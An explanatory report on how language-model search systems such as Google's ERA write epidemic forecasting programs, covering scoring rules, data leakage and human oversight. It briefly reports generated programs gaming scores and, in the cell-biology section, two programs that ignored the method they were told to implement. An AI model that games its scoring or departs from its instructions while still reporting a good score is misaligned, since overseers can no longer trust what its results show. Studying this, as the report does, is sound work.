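# Expert oversight of AI-generated scientific and forecasting models

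## What automated model building does and which decisions remain

A forecasting model is a procedure, now nearly always a computer program, that uses past data to estimate what will happen next. Specialists used to write these programs by hand, but now AI systems write them too. A language model (software trained on large amounts of text that can produce both prose and code) drafts a forecasting program, other software runs the program and scores its forecasts, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. The resulting program is called a generated model. Expert oversight means that trained people set the task, decide what to keep and check whether the result can be trusted. Much of the evidence about this oversight comes from epidemic forecasting, where teams have run generated models in real time and compared them with models that specialists built.

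### A small example

Suppose a hospital admitted 100, 120, 150 and 165 flu patients in the last four weeks. A very simple model repeats the last figure, 165, as its forecast for next week and estimates the uncertainty from the past weekly changes of 20, 30 and 15. Adding each change to 165 and subtracting each from it gives outcomes ranging from 135 to 195. This range is a prediction interval. It would normally have a probability attached, such as 95%, but three changes are far too few to justify one. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline built on the same idea, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses as a benchmark for flu forecasts.

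The model's weakness is that it ignores the rise in admissions every week. A second model could multiply the last figure by the average weekly growth, about 1.18, and forecast 195, which is at the top of the first model's interval. Both programs run without error, and we can't tell from the code which model is better. We would need next week's admissions or a good argument about flu.

Published forecasts are less certain than newcomers may expect. In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a likely range of 8,300 to 34,400 national admissions for the week ending 28 November, so the upper figure was more than four times the lower. That forecast was an ensemble, a combination of forecasts from 46 models from 36 groups.

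### Statistical and mechanistic models

Both toy models above are statistical. They extend patterns in the numbers and contain nothing about infection, whereas a mechanistic model represents the process that produces the numbers. Kandula, Yamana and colleagues ran both kinds during the 2016–17 US flu season in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* (2018).

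One of their statistical methods, nearest neighbours, searched the records for the three past stretches of flu activity that most resembled the latest weeks. It then read the next three weeks off a weighted average of what had followed, and repeated the step until it reached the end of the season. Their mechanistic model divided a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and moved them from each group to the next (and, as immunity fades, back to susceptible). In the standard form of such a model, the number of new infections per day is

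β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people, N the population and β the contact rate, which sets how readily infection passes between them. As S shrinks, so does the product, which is why a modelled epidemic slows down and ends. The team ran 300 simulations with different starting values and adjusted all of them towards each new week of data.

Past seasons are a good guide to ordinary ones, but Kandula and colleagues note that statistical models tend to lose their advantage as a season departs from the usual course. In some regions, the 2016–17 outbreaks were so large that the populations simulated by mechanistic models ran out of susceptible people while the real epidemic was still growing, and the researchers had to add more manually. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons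 of submitted forecasts and found no model type that consistently beat the others.

### The steps of a modelling project

Writing the program is one part of building a model. This section uses a common-sense division of the work; textbooks and surveys each divide it slightly differently.

| Step | What someone has to decide | In a flu admissions forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What to forecast, for which places, how far ahead | Weekly admissions by state, for this week and the next three |
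| Data | Which records to use, how to repair them, which to keep aside | Hospital reports, with a break in 2024 when mandatory reporting paused |
| Score | What counts as a good forecast | The weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises wide intervals and missed outcomes; lower is better |
| Candidate models | Which kinds of model to try | Growth rates, nearest neighbours, infection and recovery |
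| Choice | Which candidate to keep, or how to combine several | The lowest WIS over recent weeks |
| Checking | Whether the program does what it should, and whether its score can be believed | Forecasts for weeks that played no part in the choice |
| Use | Who acts on the forecast, and when to stop relying on it | Health officials who plan prevention and control |

### From automatic ARIMA to whole programs

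Automation began in the middle of the table. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, had in mind businesses with a thousand or more product lines to forecast every month and, as they put it, perhaps "nobody suitably trained" to do it. Their software chose among ARIMA models, a family of statistical models that forecast a series from its own recent values and recent errors. Even a modest version of the family has 480 members. The program fits four of them, keeps the one with the lowest value of Akaike's Information Criterion, tries up to seventeen close variations on it, moves to any that improves the value and stops when none does. The criterion is

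AIC = −2 log L + 2k

where L measures how well the fitted model accounts for the data and k counts the quantities the program had to estimate, so that a more complicated model has to earn its complications. Candidate models and choice became automatic. Somebody still had to pick the series and judge whether its past was a fair guide to its future.

In *Forecasting at Scale*, Taylor and Letham (2017) tried automatic ARIMA on daily counts of events that users created on Facebook. It made large errors when the trend had changed shortly before the forecast, and it missed the seasonal cycles. Fixing these problems meant adjusting technical settings that a typical analyst does not understand. Their own tool, Prophet, adds up a trend, seasonal cycles and holiday effects, and lets someone who knows the business enter the size of the market, the date of a product launch and a list of holidays. The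 software also forecasts from several past dates, compares the results with what happened and flags poor forecasts for a person to fix. They call this arrangement "analyst-in-the-loop".

Facebook's launch post, *Prophet: forecasting at scale* (2017), claimed that "an analyst with no training in time series methods" could improve Prophet's forecasts. This may well be true, but Taylor and Letham admitted they had "only anecdotal empirical evidence" of gains in accuracy. The analyst they describe also knows the product well and lacks only training in forecasting.

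AutoML, short for automated machine learning, widened the search to many model families and took over some of the data preparation. In *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020) examined each step of a machine-learning project and found good tools for constructing informative inputs from raw data, for tuning and for comparing models. People still formulated the task themselves, usually built the training and test sets by hand, and mostly did the final summary and recommendation themselves. Only two of the studies reviewed in *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) covered task formulation. *Fits and Starts* (2021) reported that no end-to-end system existed in companies, and that users with little technical training still had to apply their knowledge of the business after the software had finished.

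Language models removed the restriction to a fixed menu of candidate models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes and rewrites entire programs to improve a score, so its candidates can be anything that code can express. People supply the task, the data and the score. Other projects automate more of the process. *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of language-model agents that plan an epidemic modelling study, run it and write the paper. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents a platform that selects among existing forecasting models and produces structured outbreak reports, which extends automation to the last row of the table. By late 2026 it's hard to name a step that no system attempts, but an attempt is weak evidence that the system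 does the step well. Mistakes in the early rows of the table also carry through to everything below them.

### Three kinds of expertise

Building a forecasting model by hand takes knowledge of the subject, knowledge of forecasting and statistics, and the ability to write software. The data scientist Drew Conway drew a similar division as three overlapping circles, in a post that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes. He called the overlap of coding and subject knowledge without statistics the "danger zone", because people with only those two skills can produce an analysis that looks legitimate without understanding what they have made. In Simply Statistics' *Interview with Drew Conway* (2012), he placed his younger self there, recalling that he had worked as an analyst in US intelligence with plenty of coding skill and little or no formal training in statistics.

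Conway thought few people were in the zone, because anyone who learned to code and knew a subject would almost inevitably pick up some statistics along the way. Language models weaken that reason, since people can now get code without the years of learning it used to require.

This report uses three terms to show which skills a person lacks. A domain expert knows the subject, as an epidemiologist knows flu. A forecasting expert knows how to build and test forecasts on any subject. A non-specialist directs the work without either kind of expertise, and may or may not be able to program.

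US hospitals did not have to report flu admissions between the end of April and the end of October 2024. A domain expert knows that a dip in the records for those months could reflect missing reports rather than less flu. A program that treated the dip as a real fall in illness would still run, and even an excellent software engineer would find nothing wrong with the code.

Statistical training also matters for checking a forecast's stated uncertainty. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. For the CDC's national flu ensemble, Frutos and colleagues found that the intervals did so 80.8% of the time in the 2022–23 season, then 90.7% and 91.7% in the next two. A forecasting expert thinks to check this, but someone without the training may not, because an interval that is too narrow looks like any other shaded band on a chart.

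A language model that writes programs also brings some knowledge of epidemiology and statistics, because it has read a great deal about both. Aygün and colleagues got better programs when they gave their system summaries of research papers. But the search only tries to improve a given score on given data. If the data are misleading or the score rewards the wrong thing, better programs can exploit the error more fully. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model can be trusted to notice such errors, since its skill at coding isn't evidence that it can.

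### How forecasters test a model

When a search produces a hundred candidate models and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score is luck, because a few candidates will fit the weeks used for scoring by accident. Forecasters therefore use validation data to choose among candidates, then judge the winner on test data held back until the choice is final. The split has to follow time order, because a model fitted to data from March has an unfair advantage in forecasting February. Aygün and colleagues chose each model on six weeks of COVID-19 data and scored it on the period that followed, then moved the window forward and repeated the process.

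Their test was still retrospective, meaning that it covered a past period whose outcomes were already known when the model was built. Such tests risk data leakage, in which a model is built or tested with information that nobody would have had on the day of the forecast. Hospitals correct their figures for weeks afterwards, so today's records of the period before a forecast differ from those available at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced ERA's reported 11% advantage over the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble to leakage from these corrections. ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the latest figure had hardly changed since the forecast date.

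In a prospective test, forecasters submit their numbers before anyone knows the outcome, so neither the outcome nor later corrections can influence the forecasts. Forecast hubs exist largely to make such tests routine. Teams send forecasts to these shared sites every week, in one format and for the same places and dates. A CDC speaker recalls in *Redefining pandemic preparedness* that before the agency opened its flu hub, FluSight, in the 2013–14 season, most groups published results months or years after the event and used different targets and measures of success.

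Hubs also make it easy to build ensembles. FluSight takes the median of the submissions, giving every team equal weight, and Hines and colleagues found that this ensemble was among the top performers every year. Unequal weighting is hard to get right. In each of three seasons, Frutos and colleagues found a weighted ensemble that beat the unweighted median, but it was a different one each time. In 2022–23 the weighted averages did far worse than the median at national level, with a best WIS of 6,018 against 2,590.

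*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test for generated models. The team submitted forecasts throughout the 2025–26 US respiratory season, and its ensemble of machine-written models matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). This is strong evidence that generated models can forecast well, but much weaker evidence about who can direct the work. Nicholas Reich co-wrote both this paper and the FluSight ensemble study, so the project had forecasting expertise. A non-specialist with the same software might have asked a worse question or accepted a worse answer.

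Judging a generated model is separate from building one, and a person may be able to do either without the other. Errors can also stay hidden when the program runs and the score is good. The ERA comparison, for example, appeared in *Nature* with a leak still in it. Bracher and Funk became suspicious partly because a large share of the gain fell in the last week of December, and people who work with hospital data know that the first figures for that week are especially unreliable.

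## How language models and search write forecasting programs

Google's ERA produces forecasting models by large-scale trial and error. A language model rewrites earlier programs, and a search procedure chooses which one it rewrites next. Aygün and colleagues describe the process in enough detail to follow a COVID-19 search from beginning to end.

### From prompt to score

Each round began with a prompt, the text that the language model works from. For COVID-19, the prompt contained a description of the forecasting task, the scoring rule, the data and often a research idea, such as a short account of a published method. After the first round, it also contained an earlier program and its score. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the experiments, then wrote a new Python program.

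The task followed the rules of the CDC's COVID-19 forecast hub. A program had to forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, which described its uncertainty. For example, the outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. One week's submission contained 52 × 4 × 23 = 4,784 numbers.

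ERA ran each program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where faulty code can't damage anything else. The program learned from past admissions and forecast the validation weeks, and ERA calculated the average WIS of those forecasts. In the earlier example of a hospital with rising flu admissions, the first program might have repeated last week's figure of 165. The language model could then have rewritten the program to follow recent growth, and the new score would have shown whether the change improved the forecasts.

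The team supplied weekly admissions going back to August 2020 and the population of each place. They did little to clean the records beyond replacing missing values with zeros, so that the search could find programs that ran and earned a score. A zero can also mean that nobody was admitted, and the table doesn't show which zeros were missing values. Rewriting the programs could not restore this distinction, because every candidate started from the same table.

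### Choosing the next program to rewrite

ERA keeps every program it has run, because a search that only rewrites the best program so far can stall when small changes to that program no longer help, while a weaker program of a different kind still has room to improve. The programs form a tree, with the starting program at the root and each program's rewrites branching off from it. ERA can go back to any point in the tree.

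To choose, ERA calculates a value for every program and rewrites the one with the highest. The value is called PUCT, for Predictor + Upper Confidence bound applied to Trees:

PUCT(u) = R(u) + c × P × √N / (1 + V(u))

- u is a program in the tree, and n is the number of programs in the tree.
- R(u) is the program's rank score. The worst program gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall at equal steps in between. A program that ranks k-th from the bottom gets (k − 1)/(n − 1).
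- V(u) counts visits. A new program starts at 1 and gains 1 whenever ERA adds another program anywhere below it in the tree.
- N is the sum of V over all the programs.
- P is 1/n, so it is the same for every program.
- c sets the weight of the second half of the formula. Aygün and colleagues used c = 1, which had worked well on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

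R(u) favours programs with good scores. The second half of the formula shrinks as V(u) grows, so it favours programs that ERA has rarely built on.

Suppose ERA has produced 11 programs: a starting program, six rewrites of it, and four rewrites of program A, which is one of those six. A has the best WIS. Program B, another of the six, has the second best, and ERA has not tried to rewrite it. The starting program has 11 visits, A has 5 and the other nine have 1 each, so N is 25 and √N is 5.

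For A: 1 + 1 × (1/11) × 5 / (1 + 5) = 1.076

For B: 0.9 + 1 × (1/11) × 5 / (1 + 1) = 1.127

ERA rewrites B, although A has the better score, because it has already built on A four times. Suppose the new program scores worse than both A and B. The tree now has 12 programs, N has risen to 28 and B has 2 visits. A's value is now 1.07 and B's is 1.06, so ERA rewrites A next.

Only the ranking of the programs matters here, so the choice would be the same whether B trailed A by a tenth of a WIS point or by ten points. Using ranks makes it easier to keep one value of c across tasks with very different score scales.

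ERA's search is "flat", meaning that it compares all the programs in the tree at once. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that inspired this search, instead starts at the root and works down the branches. When ERA's search ends, it returns the program with the best score. Each COVID-19 search ran to 2,000 programs, although scores usually stopped improving after 300 to 1,000.

A simpler method than ERA's search is to ask the language model for many separate programs and keep the best. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA searches of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 separate attempts on a flu forecasting task. The figures are WIS on the validation data, so lower is better.

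| Language model | Best of 1,000 separate attempts | ERA search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Search beat separate attempts with all five language models, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about half a point, less than the roughly one point by which scores typically varied from run to run. The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the search. Separate attempts by GPT-5 beat full searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores come from the data that guided the search, so they measure how well ERA raises a score and are only indirect evidence of how well its programs forecast new weeks.

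### Feeding in and combining published methods

A language model learns many forecasting methods in training, but ERA's most successful programs came from searches in which people told the model which published method to use. For COVID-19, the team started from eight models that other groups had submitted to the hub. They chose models they could reproduce from past admissions that covered every forecast horizon and had been in the hub for at least 12 weeks.

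Teams that submit to the hub provide a short description of their method. Aygün and colleagues turned each description into an instruction by putting "Use a" or "Use an" in front of it. One of the eight was UMass-ar6_pooled, a statistical model described in three sentences. It takes the fourth root of admissions and forecasts each week's value from those of the previous six weeks. All states share the same coefficients, but each has its own estimate of random variation. The fourth root turns 10,000 into 10 and 16 into 2, which stops the largest states from dominating the shared coefficients. The description leaves many choices open, and ERA searched for the versions that scored best.

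Six of the eight rebuilt models scored better than the originals. The other two lacked outside data that the original teams had used. There is reason for some caution about the six better scores, because the original teams submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, while ERA's programs forecast weeks that were already over.

The team then combined the models in pairs. They took the best program from each of the eight searches and asked Gemini to explain the similarities and differences within each pair. They put this explanation into a new prompt, with an instruction to combine the best parts of both programs, and ERA began a new search. The preprint reports 28 hybrids, one for each possible pair, while the revised paper reports 26. In both versions, 11 hybrids scored better than both parents.

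Two simple models appeared most often as parents of the hybrids that later beat the hub's ensemble. UMass-ar6_pooled predicts from recent weeks, and CMU-climate_baseline predicts from what is typical for the time of year. One of these hybrids combined UMass-ar6_pooled with CEPH-Rtrend_covid, an epidemiological model that estimates how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Another combined CMU-climate_baseline with a machine-learning model, which then only had to predict short-term departures from the usual seasonal pattern.

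One such combination comes from cell biology, where researchers who pool gene-activity measurements from several laboratories must remove differences the laboratories introduced while keeping the real differences between cells. The team asked ERA to implement BBKNN, which links similar cells across batches of data. On attempt 429, the language model wrote a program that first applied an older method, ComBat, to remove broad differences between batches, and then ran BBKNN on the result. The final program scored 14% higher than the best published method. To find out why, the team edited the code by hand and confirmed that the ComBat step improved both ERA's program and the original BBKNN.

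The team also asked two other Google tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, for distinct approaches. One of the COVID-19 proposals was to simulate thousands of possible futures, including the arrival of new variants. Another was to detect sudden shifts in the data and retrain the model after each one. People screened the tools' proposals before ERA turned them into programs.

People also intervened between searches. The team wanted one program that could handle all 28 forecasting datasets in the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Its early version had an error of 0.82, where 1 is the error of a simple seasonal forecast. The team then let the program choose among more preset configurations and advised the language model to use a software library of public holidays, which anyone who has forecast sales or electricity demand would probably have suggested too. In a later run, the error fell to 0.77.

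### The retrospective COVID-19 results

The paper reports two separate comparisons with the hub's ensemble. One covers the 2024–25 season and uses the moving six-week validation window described earlier. ERA's forecasts averaged a WIS of 26, against 29 for the ensemble, an improvement of about 10%. ERA also beat the ensemble in most states and finished ahead of every individual model in the comparison, which included only models with forecasts for at least 75% of the season.

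However, ERA's forecasts and the ensemble's were based on different versions of the data. Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, by which time hospitals had corrected many of their earlier figures. Bracher and Funk identified this leak of later corrections, which may explain some or all of ERA's lead.

The claim in the paper's abstract that 14 generated models beat the CDC ensemble comes from the other comparison, which covers forecasts made on just three dates (5, 12 and 19 April 2025). The team chose the programs using validation data from 22 February to 29 March, then tested them on those three weeks. Of the 14 models, ten were hybrids, two were based on ideas from Deep Research, one was based on an idea from AI co-scientist, and one was a rebuilt model.

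Each model made 624 forecasts, covering three dates, four horizons and 52 places. These provide less evidence than 624 independent forecasts would, because they all come from the same few weeks of spring, and forecasts for neighbouring states and overlapping weeks tend to be right or wrong together. The test also can't show how well the 14 models would forecast the start of a winter wave. The winning models came from a larger group of at least 34 candidates, including eight rebuilt models and 26 hybrids, and nine generated models did worse than the hub's simple baseline.

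I would therefore give little weight to the number 14.

 The pattern among the winners is more informative, since simple seasonal and recent-trend models kept turning up in the best combinations.

### The referees' objections

*Nature* published the paper's anonymous reviews in a *Peer Review File*. The referees found the range of results impressive but asked for major changes. One objected that a single attempt and the best of 1,000 attempts were weak baselines, and that AIDE, the only outside system in the Kaggle comparison, was out of date. The same referee pointed out that the GIFT-Eval results used a leaderboard from 18 May 2025, before several strong competitors had appeared, and called the abstract's claim of state-of-the-art time series forecasting false.

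In the revision, Aygün and colleagues dropped that claim from the abstract but kept the May leaderboard and gave its date. They kept the comparison with AIDE while acknowledging that newer agent systems had shown "more impressive performance". Their main addition was the test of five language models against separate attempts. This shows that the search helps with models other than Gemini, but not how ERA compares with the rival systems the referee named.

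Another referee asked for repeated runs with a statistical analysis, tests of which components mattered, and an account of the computing cost. The preprint had already included some repeated runs. The revised paper adds the typical variation between runs and a table of costs for each program in a search. But its comparison of language models gives the best of three runs for each method. This is fair because both methods get three tries, but a user who runs one search should expect a somewhat worse score.

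The dispute over code matters most for outside checking. Google released the best programs from each task and a viewer for some of the search trees, but had not released the search code. One referee considered this inconsistent with *Nature*'s reporting standards, though not a reason to reject the paper. Other researchers can inspect a winning program, but without the search code they can't find out how often the same search would fail. Google has since opened ERA's core technology to trusted testers, according to Webtekno's Turkish news article *Google Yapay Zekâsı Gribe Yönelik Hastane Yatışlarını Tahmin Etmede Zirvede*. Testers can run new searches, which is useful, but their access is narrower than what publishing the code would provide.

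The referees also disagreed about the released programs. One considered it a strength that experts could read and verify the code, while another thought the programs were still hard to understand and validate. The first referee also stated that public health was outside the reviewers' expertise and that their report did not assess whether the public health results were valid in that field. Referees could therefore review the search method carefully without addressing the problem of corrected hospital data.

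### The 2025–26 season

A prospective test avoids that problem. Google began submitting flu forecasts for every state, up to four weeks ahead, when the CDC's challenge opened in November 2025 (Google Research, 2026). The team joined the COVID-19 hub late in the year and also submitted forecasts to a new hub for RSV.

Martinson and colleagues built their ensemble from several generated models that used different methods. RSV was a harder test of the search because there was little past data. In separate retrospective experiments, they found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented score gaming, and that an automated judge helped keep programs faithful to the scientific theory they were supposed to implement.

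Martinson and colleagues report that their ensemble "matched or outperformed" the CDC hub ensembles, which allows for ties, and Google Research describes its flu and COVID-19 forecasts as "at or near the top" of the public leaderboards. So the generated models did not lead everywhere. The COVID-19 result covers a shorter period because Google joined that hub later. RSV had no public leaderboard, and Google Research's post bases its claim of similarly strong performance on the company's internal analysis.

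The leaderboards rank forecasts by WIS on log-transformed admissions, so a model's score depends roughly on its percentage errors. Suppose a model forecasts 120 admissions in a small state that has 100, and 1,200 in a large state that has 1,000. The second error is ten times the first on the ordinary scale, but the two are equal on the log scale. Small states therefore count for more than they would if WIS were averaged on the ordinary scale. The same forecasts can also rank differently on the two scales.

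Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs both leaderboards. He is also a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. This is a conflict of interest, but his ability to favour one team is limited because the submissions and outcomes are public and anyone can recalculate the scores. A comparison still depends on the choice of weeks, places, models and scale.

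Evaluators in this field often compete as well. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group enters its own models and also publishes scores for everyone else's. For flu, Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) lists two Google entries, FluEns and FluBoostQR, alongside the CDC's ensemble. The COVID-19 edition also includes a Google ensemble, but its "common" comparison leaves out a group of models called PyRenew because they forecast too few horizons. If a second group scores the same submissions, it is easier to spot a ranking that depends on one evaluator's choices such as this.

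Google's flu forecasts were part of the ensemble they were compared with. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's FluEns among the 37 forecasts, from 29 groups, that made up the ensemble. One forecast has little effect on a median of 37, so this probably changed the comparison only slightly. The CDC also warned that forecasts had become less accurate during rapid changes that season, and a model can rank well in such weeks even if its forecasts are far off.

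*Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026), published on 30 September 2026, reported that the CDC had found Google's model the best at forecasting flu admissions. The end-of-season evaluation covered 39 models, according to a Turkish news article from Webtekno. Zahra Shamsi helps lead Google's forecasting project, so the announcement is the winning team's account of the CDC's result. Neither source can replace the CDC's own scores, which would also show how far ahead Google's model was.

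Even a clear win would cover only one season, and Hines and colleagues found that model performance in FluSight varied from year to year. They also found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately. Google's generated models were new to the challenge, so their result goes against that pattern, although the team could draw on Reich's experience with forecast hubs.

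## Defining the task and the score

Before ERA can rank two programs, someone has to decide what the programs should forecast and how to compare them. For COVID-19, the CDC's hub had already made most of these decisions, and Aygün and colleagues adopted its target, horizons and scoring rule. People who want to forecast something that no hub covers have to specify these themselves. If they choose badly, they won't be able to tell from the search, because the scores still improve from one program to the next.

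### The task

The target is the quantity to forecast. Before the pandemic, FluSight teams forecast the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, which doctors identify by symptoms. COVID-19 can cause the same symptoms, and the pandemic also changed when people went to a doctor. FluSight therefore switched to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu in the 2021–22 season, as *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) describes. A program could have forecast the old target very well while giving officials little information about flu. An epidemiologist would see the problem, but a non-expert would have little reason to distrust a column labelled "influenza-like illness". Most hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until February 2022, so the teams began with very little past data on the new target.

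The horizon should depend on what people will do with the forecast. A hospital that needs three weeks to hire temporary nurses can't do much with even an excellent one-week forecast. But longer horizons are harder to forecast. In 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 85.8% of the time one week ahead and 77.9% of the time four weeks ahead. When a search averages its score over all four horizons, the largest errors usually come from the later weeks, so it tends to select programs that do well on those weeks, which is a poor use of the search if nobody needs the four-week forecasts.

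Someone also has to decide which data a program may use. Information from after the forecast date should clearly be excluded, but other exclusions are less obvious. In the cell biology task, where programs combine gene-activity measurements from several laboratories, Aygün and colleagues left out a published method called scANVI because it learns from the cell-type labels that the benchmark uses to calculate its scores. The rules can also cover software. For their general forecasting program on GIFT-Eval, the team allowed only basic libraries for arithmetic, tables and public holidays, so the search could not rely on a ready-made forecasting package.

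Finally, a program may have to meet conditions that its score doesn't measure, such as finishing within an hour or following a particular scientific theory. The cell biology searches ran on samples of 20,000 cells, while the final benchmark contained more than 1.7 million. The team had not screened out programs that would run short of memory or time on larger datasets. One program based on BBKNN, the method behind the team's best result, completed only 30 of the benchmark's 78 measurements.

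Experts also read the code of 30 programs that were supposed to implement a named method, and found two that did not. One used ComBat despite instructions to use LIGER. The other was supposed to implement Scanorama but called an existing package for a different method. This may not matter to someone who only wants the highest score, but the first program is useless for learning how well LIGER works, and a reader couldn't tell that from its score.

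### The weighted interval score

*EpiFlow* (2026) describes the WIS as the de facto standard for judging epidemic forecasts that state their uncertainty. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to apply it to the forecasts that teams were sending to the COVID-19 hub. The score combines the error of the median forecast with a separate score for each prediction interval. The interval score is

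IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and d is the distance by which the outcome falls outside it (zero if the outcome is inside). α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval. A narrow interval scores well unless it misses.

For a forecast with median m, outcome y and K intervals,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

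where Σ means adding up the terms for all K intervals. The hub's 23 quantiles supply a median and 11 intervals, which range from 10% to 98%. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals and the same weights.

Once the weights are multiplied out, each interval adds (α/2) × its width, plus d, the distance by which it misses the observed value. For an 80% interval, each admission of width adds 0.1 and each admission of distance adds 1, before the final division.

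Suppose two models both forecast a median of 100 admissions and give a single 80% interval. Forecast A has the interval 80–120 and forecast B has 95–105. In a quiet week with 102 admissions, their scores are:

A: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 40) / 1.5 = 3.33

B: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) / 1.5 = 1.33

In a surge, with 130 admissions, both intervals miss:

A: (0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 + 10) / 1.5 = 19.33

B: (0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 25) / 1.5 = 27.33

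Over nine quiet weeks and one surge, A's scores total 49.33 and B's total 39.33. The lower total is better, so B ranks first, although it is clearly worse in the week of the surge, when the hospital most needed a warning.

The arithmetic is correct. B's interval contained the outcome in nine weeks out of ten, which is more often than an 80% interval needs to. The WIS is a proper score, so forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one admission adds 0.1 to the sum every week and subtracts 1 in each week when the outcome is higher still. This lowers the sum only if the outcome is higher more than one week in ten, which is the threshold that defines the upper end of an 80% interval. With two surges in ten weeks, A and B would tie at 65.33.

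But the WIS gives errors of the same size the same weight, even though they may not matter equally to a hospital. Thirty unexpected patients on full wards can lead to cancelled operations, whereas an interval that is 30 admissions too wide in a quiet week does little harm. Choosing a score therefore means deciding which errors matter most, and officials who plan for surges might reasonably prefer A.

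They could build that preference into the score by giving extra weight to the upper quantiles in all weeks. If they counted only the weeks that turned out to be surges, the search would favour programs that forecast a surge every week. A domain expert can say which errors do the most damage, but a forecasting expert is needed to turn this into a formula without such side effects.

The choice of scale can matter just as much. On a log scale, a forecast of twice the actual number gets the same penalty as a forecast of half of it, while on the ordinary scale the overestimate gets twice the penalty. In the 2022–23 FluSight season, the JHU_IDD-CovidSP model came last of 18 on the ordinary scale, with a WIS 88% worse than the simple baseline's. On the log scale it came sixth, 18% better than the baseline. Its errors were probably large in numbers of patients but more modest as percentages. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH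 moved in the opposite direction, from 16% better than the baseline to 7% worse. The same five models took the top places on both scales, so the choice mattered less for the leaders.

Switching to logarithms doesn't rescue forecast A. The ten-week totals become 0.47 for A and 0.36 for B, so B still wins.

### Low, narrow forecasts in quiet weeks

Real forecasts show the same contrast between quiet weeks and surges. The *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that the ensemble's best scores came in July 2022 and May 2023, when there was little flu. In 2022–23, its worst one-week forecasts were for late November, as admissions climbed steeply towards their December peak. In one week of that rise, its 95% intervals contained only 29% of the outcomes. If a search validates its candidate models mostly on quiet weeks, the scores will therefore give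 very little information about how well those models forecast surges, when people most need them.

One of ERA's referees raised this concern in the *Peer Review File*, writing that in some phases of COVID-19, "simply predicting a low constant value with low variance" can improve scores considerably. The referee asked for plots of the forecasts to check that ERA's scores were not just the result of happening to be tested in such a phase.

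The team added plots of forecasts from April 2025 for several places, and plots that followed selected places through the whole 2024–25 season. They concluded that the gains were not "confined to low-variance prediction periods". The referee found the plots helpful but couldn't easily see why some forecasts were better than others, because each curve had only a few points. The best hybrid's forecasts looked like straight lines that happened to work well. Its clearest advantage was narrower intervals that still usually contained the outcome.

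Forecast B also wins this way in the example. The hybrid's average WIS over the three April weeks was 11.63, against 12.85 for the hub's ensemble. The ensemble averaged 29 over the whole season, so the numbers in April were probably small. If the outcomes stayed inside the hybrid's narrow intervals, those intervals were appropriate and its better score was deserved.

Only the season-long plots include a winter wave, and they show a different set of generated models, from ERA's repeated searches. In the April test, these models did worse than the ensemble, with an average WIS of 14.39. The team replied that they had chosen the test period blindly and that it happened to suit those models poorly. This is plausible, but separate scores for rising, peak and falling weeks would have answered the referee more directly than plots of a few states.

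### Inventing a score

Forecasters had already studied and used the COVID-19 task's scoring rule for years. Another referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that ERA leaves scoring to the user, and that the paper did not discuss how a scientist would design a score for a new problem. The team agreed, writing that inventing a metric outside standard machine-learning tasks "requires significant scientific creativity".

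Their example was a later project on cosmic strings, hypothetical thin defects left over from the early universe. The physicists wanted an exact formula for an integral that earlier researchers had solved only approximately. They had no observations to compare with, so they scored each proposed formula by how closely it matched high-precision numerical calculations at many randomly chosen settings. This works because checking a formula is much easier than finding one, but someone had to understand the problem well enough to see that such a check was possible.

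The team added that scientists often have to revise a score after seeing the solutions it produces. A solution can score very well and still fail to do what they wanted, so they change the score and search again. This is harder for a non-specialist, who would first have to recognise the failure. A language model could suggest a score, but the user would still have to judge whether it was suitable.

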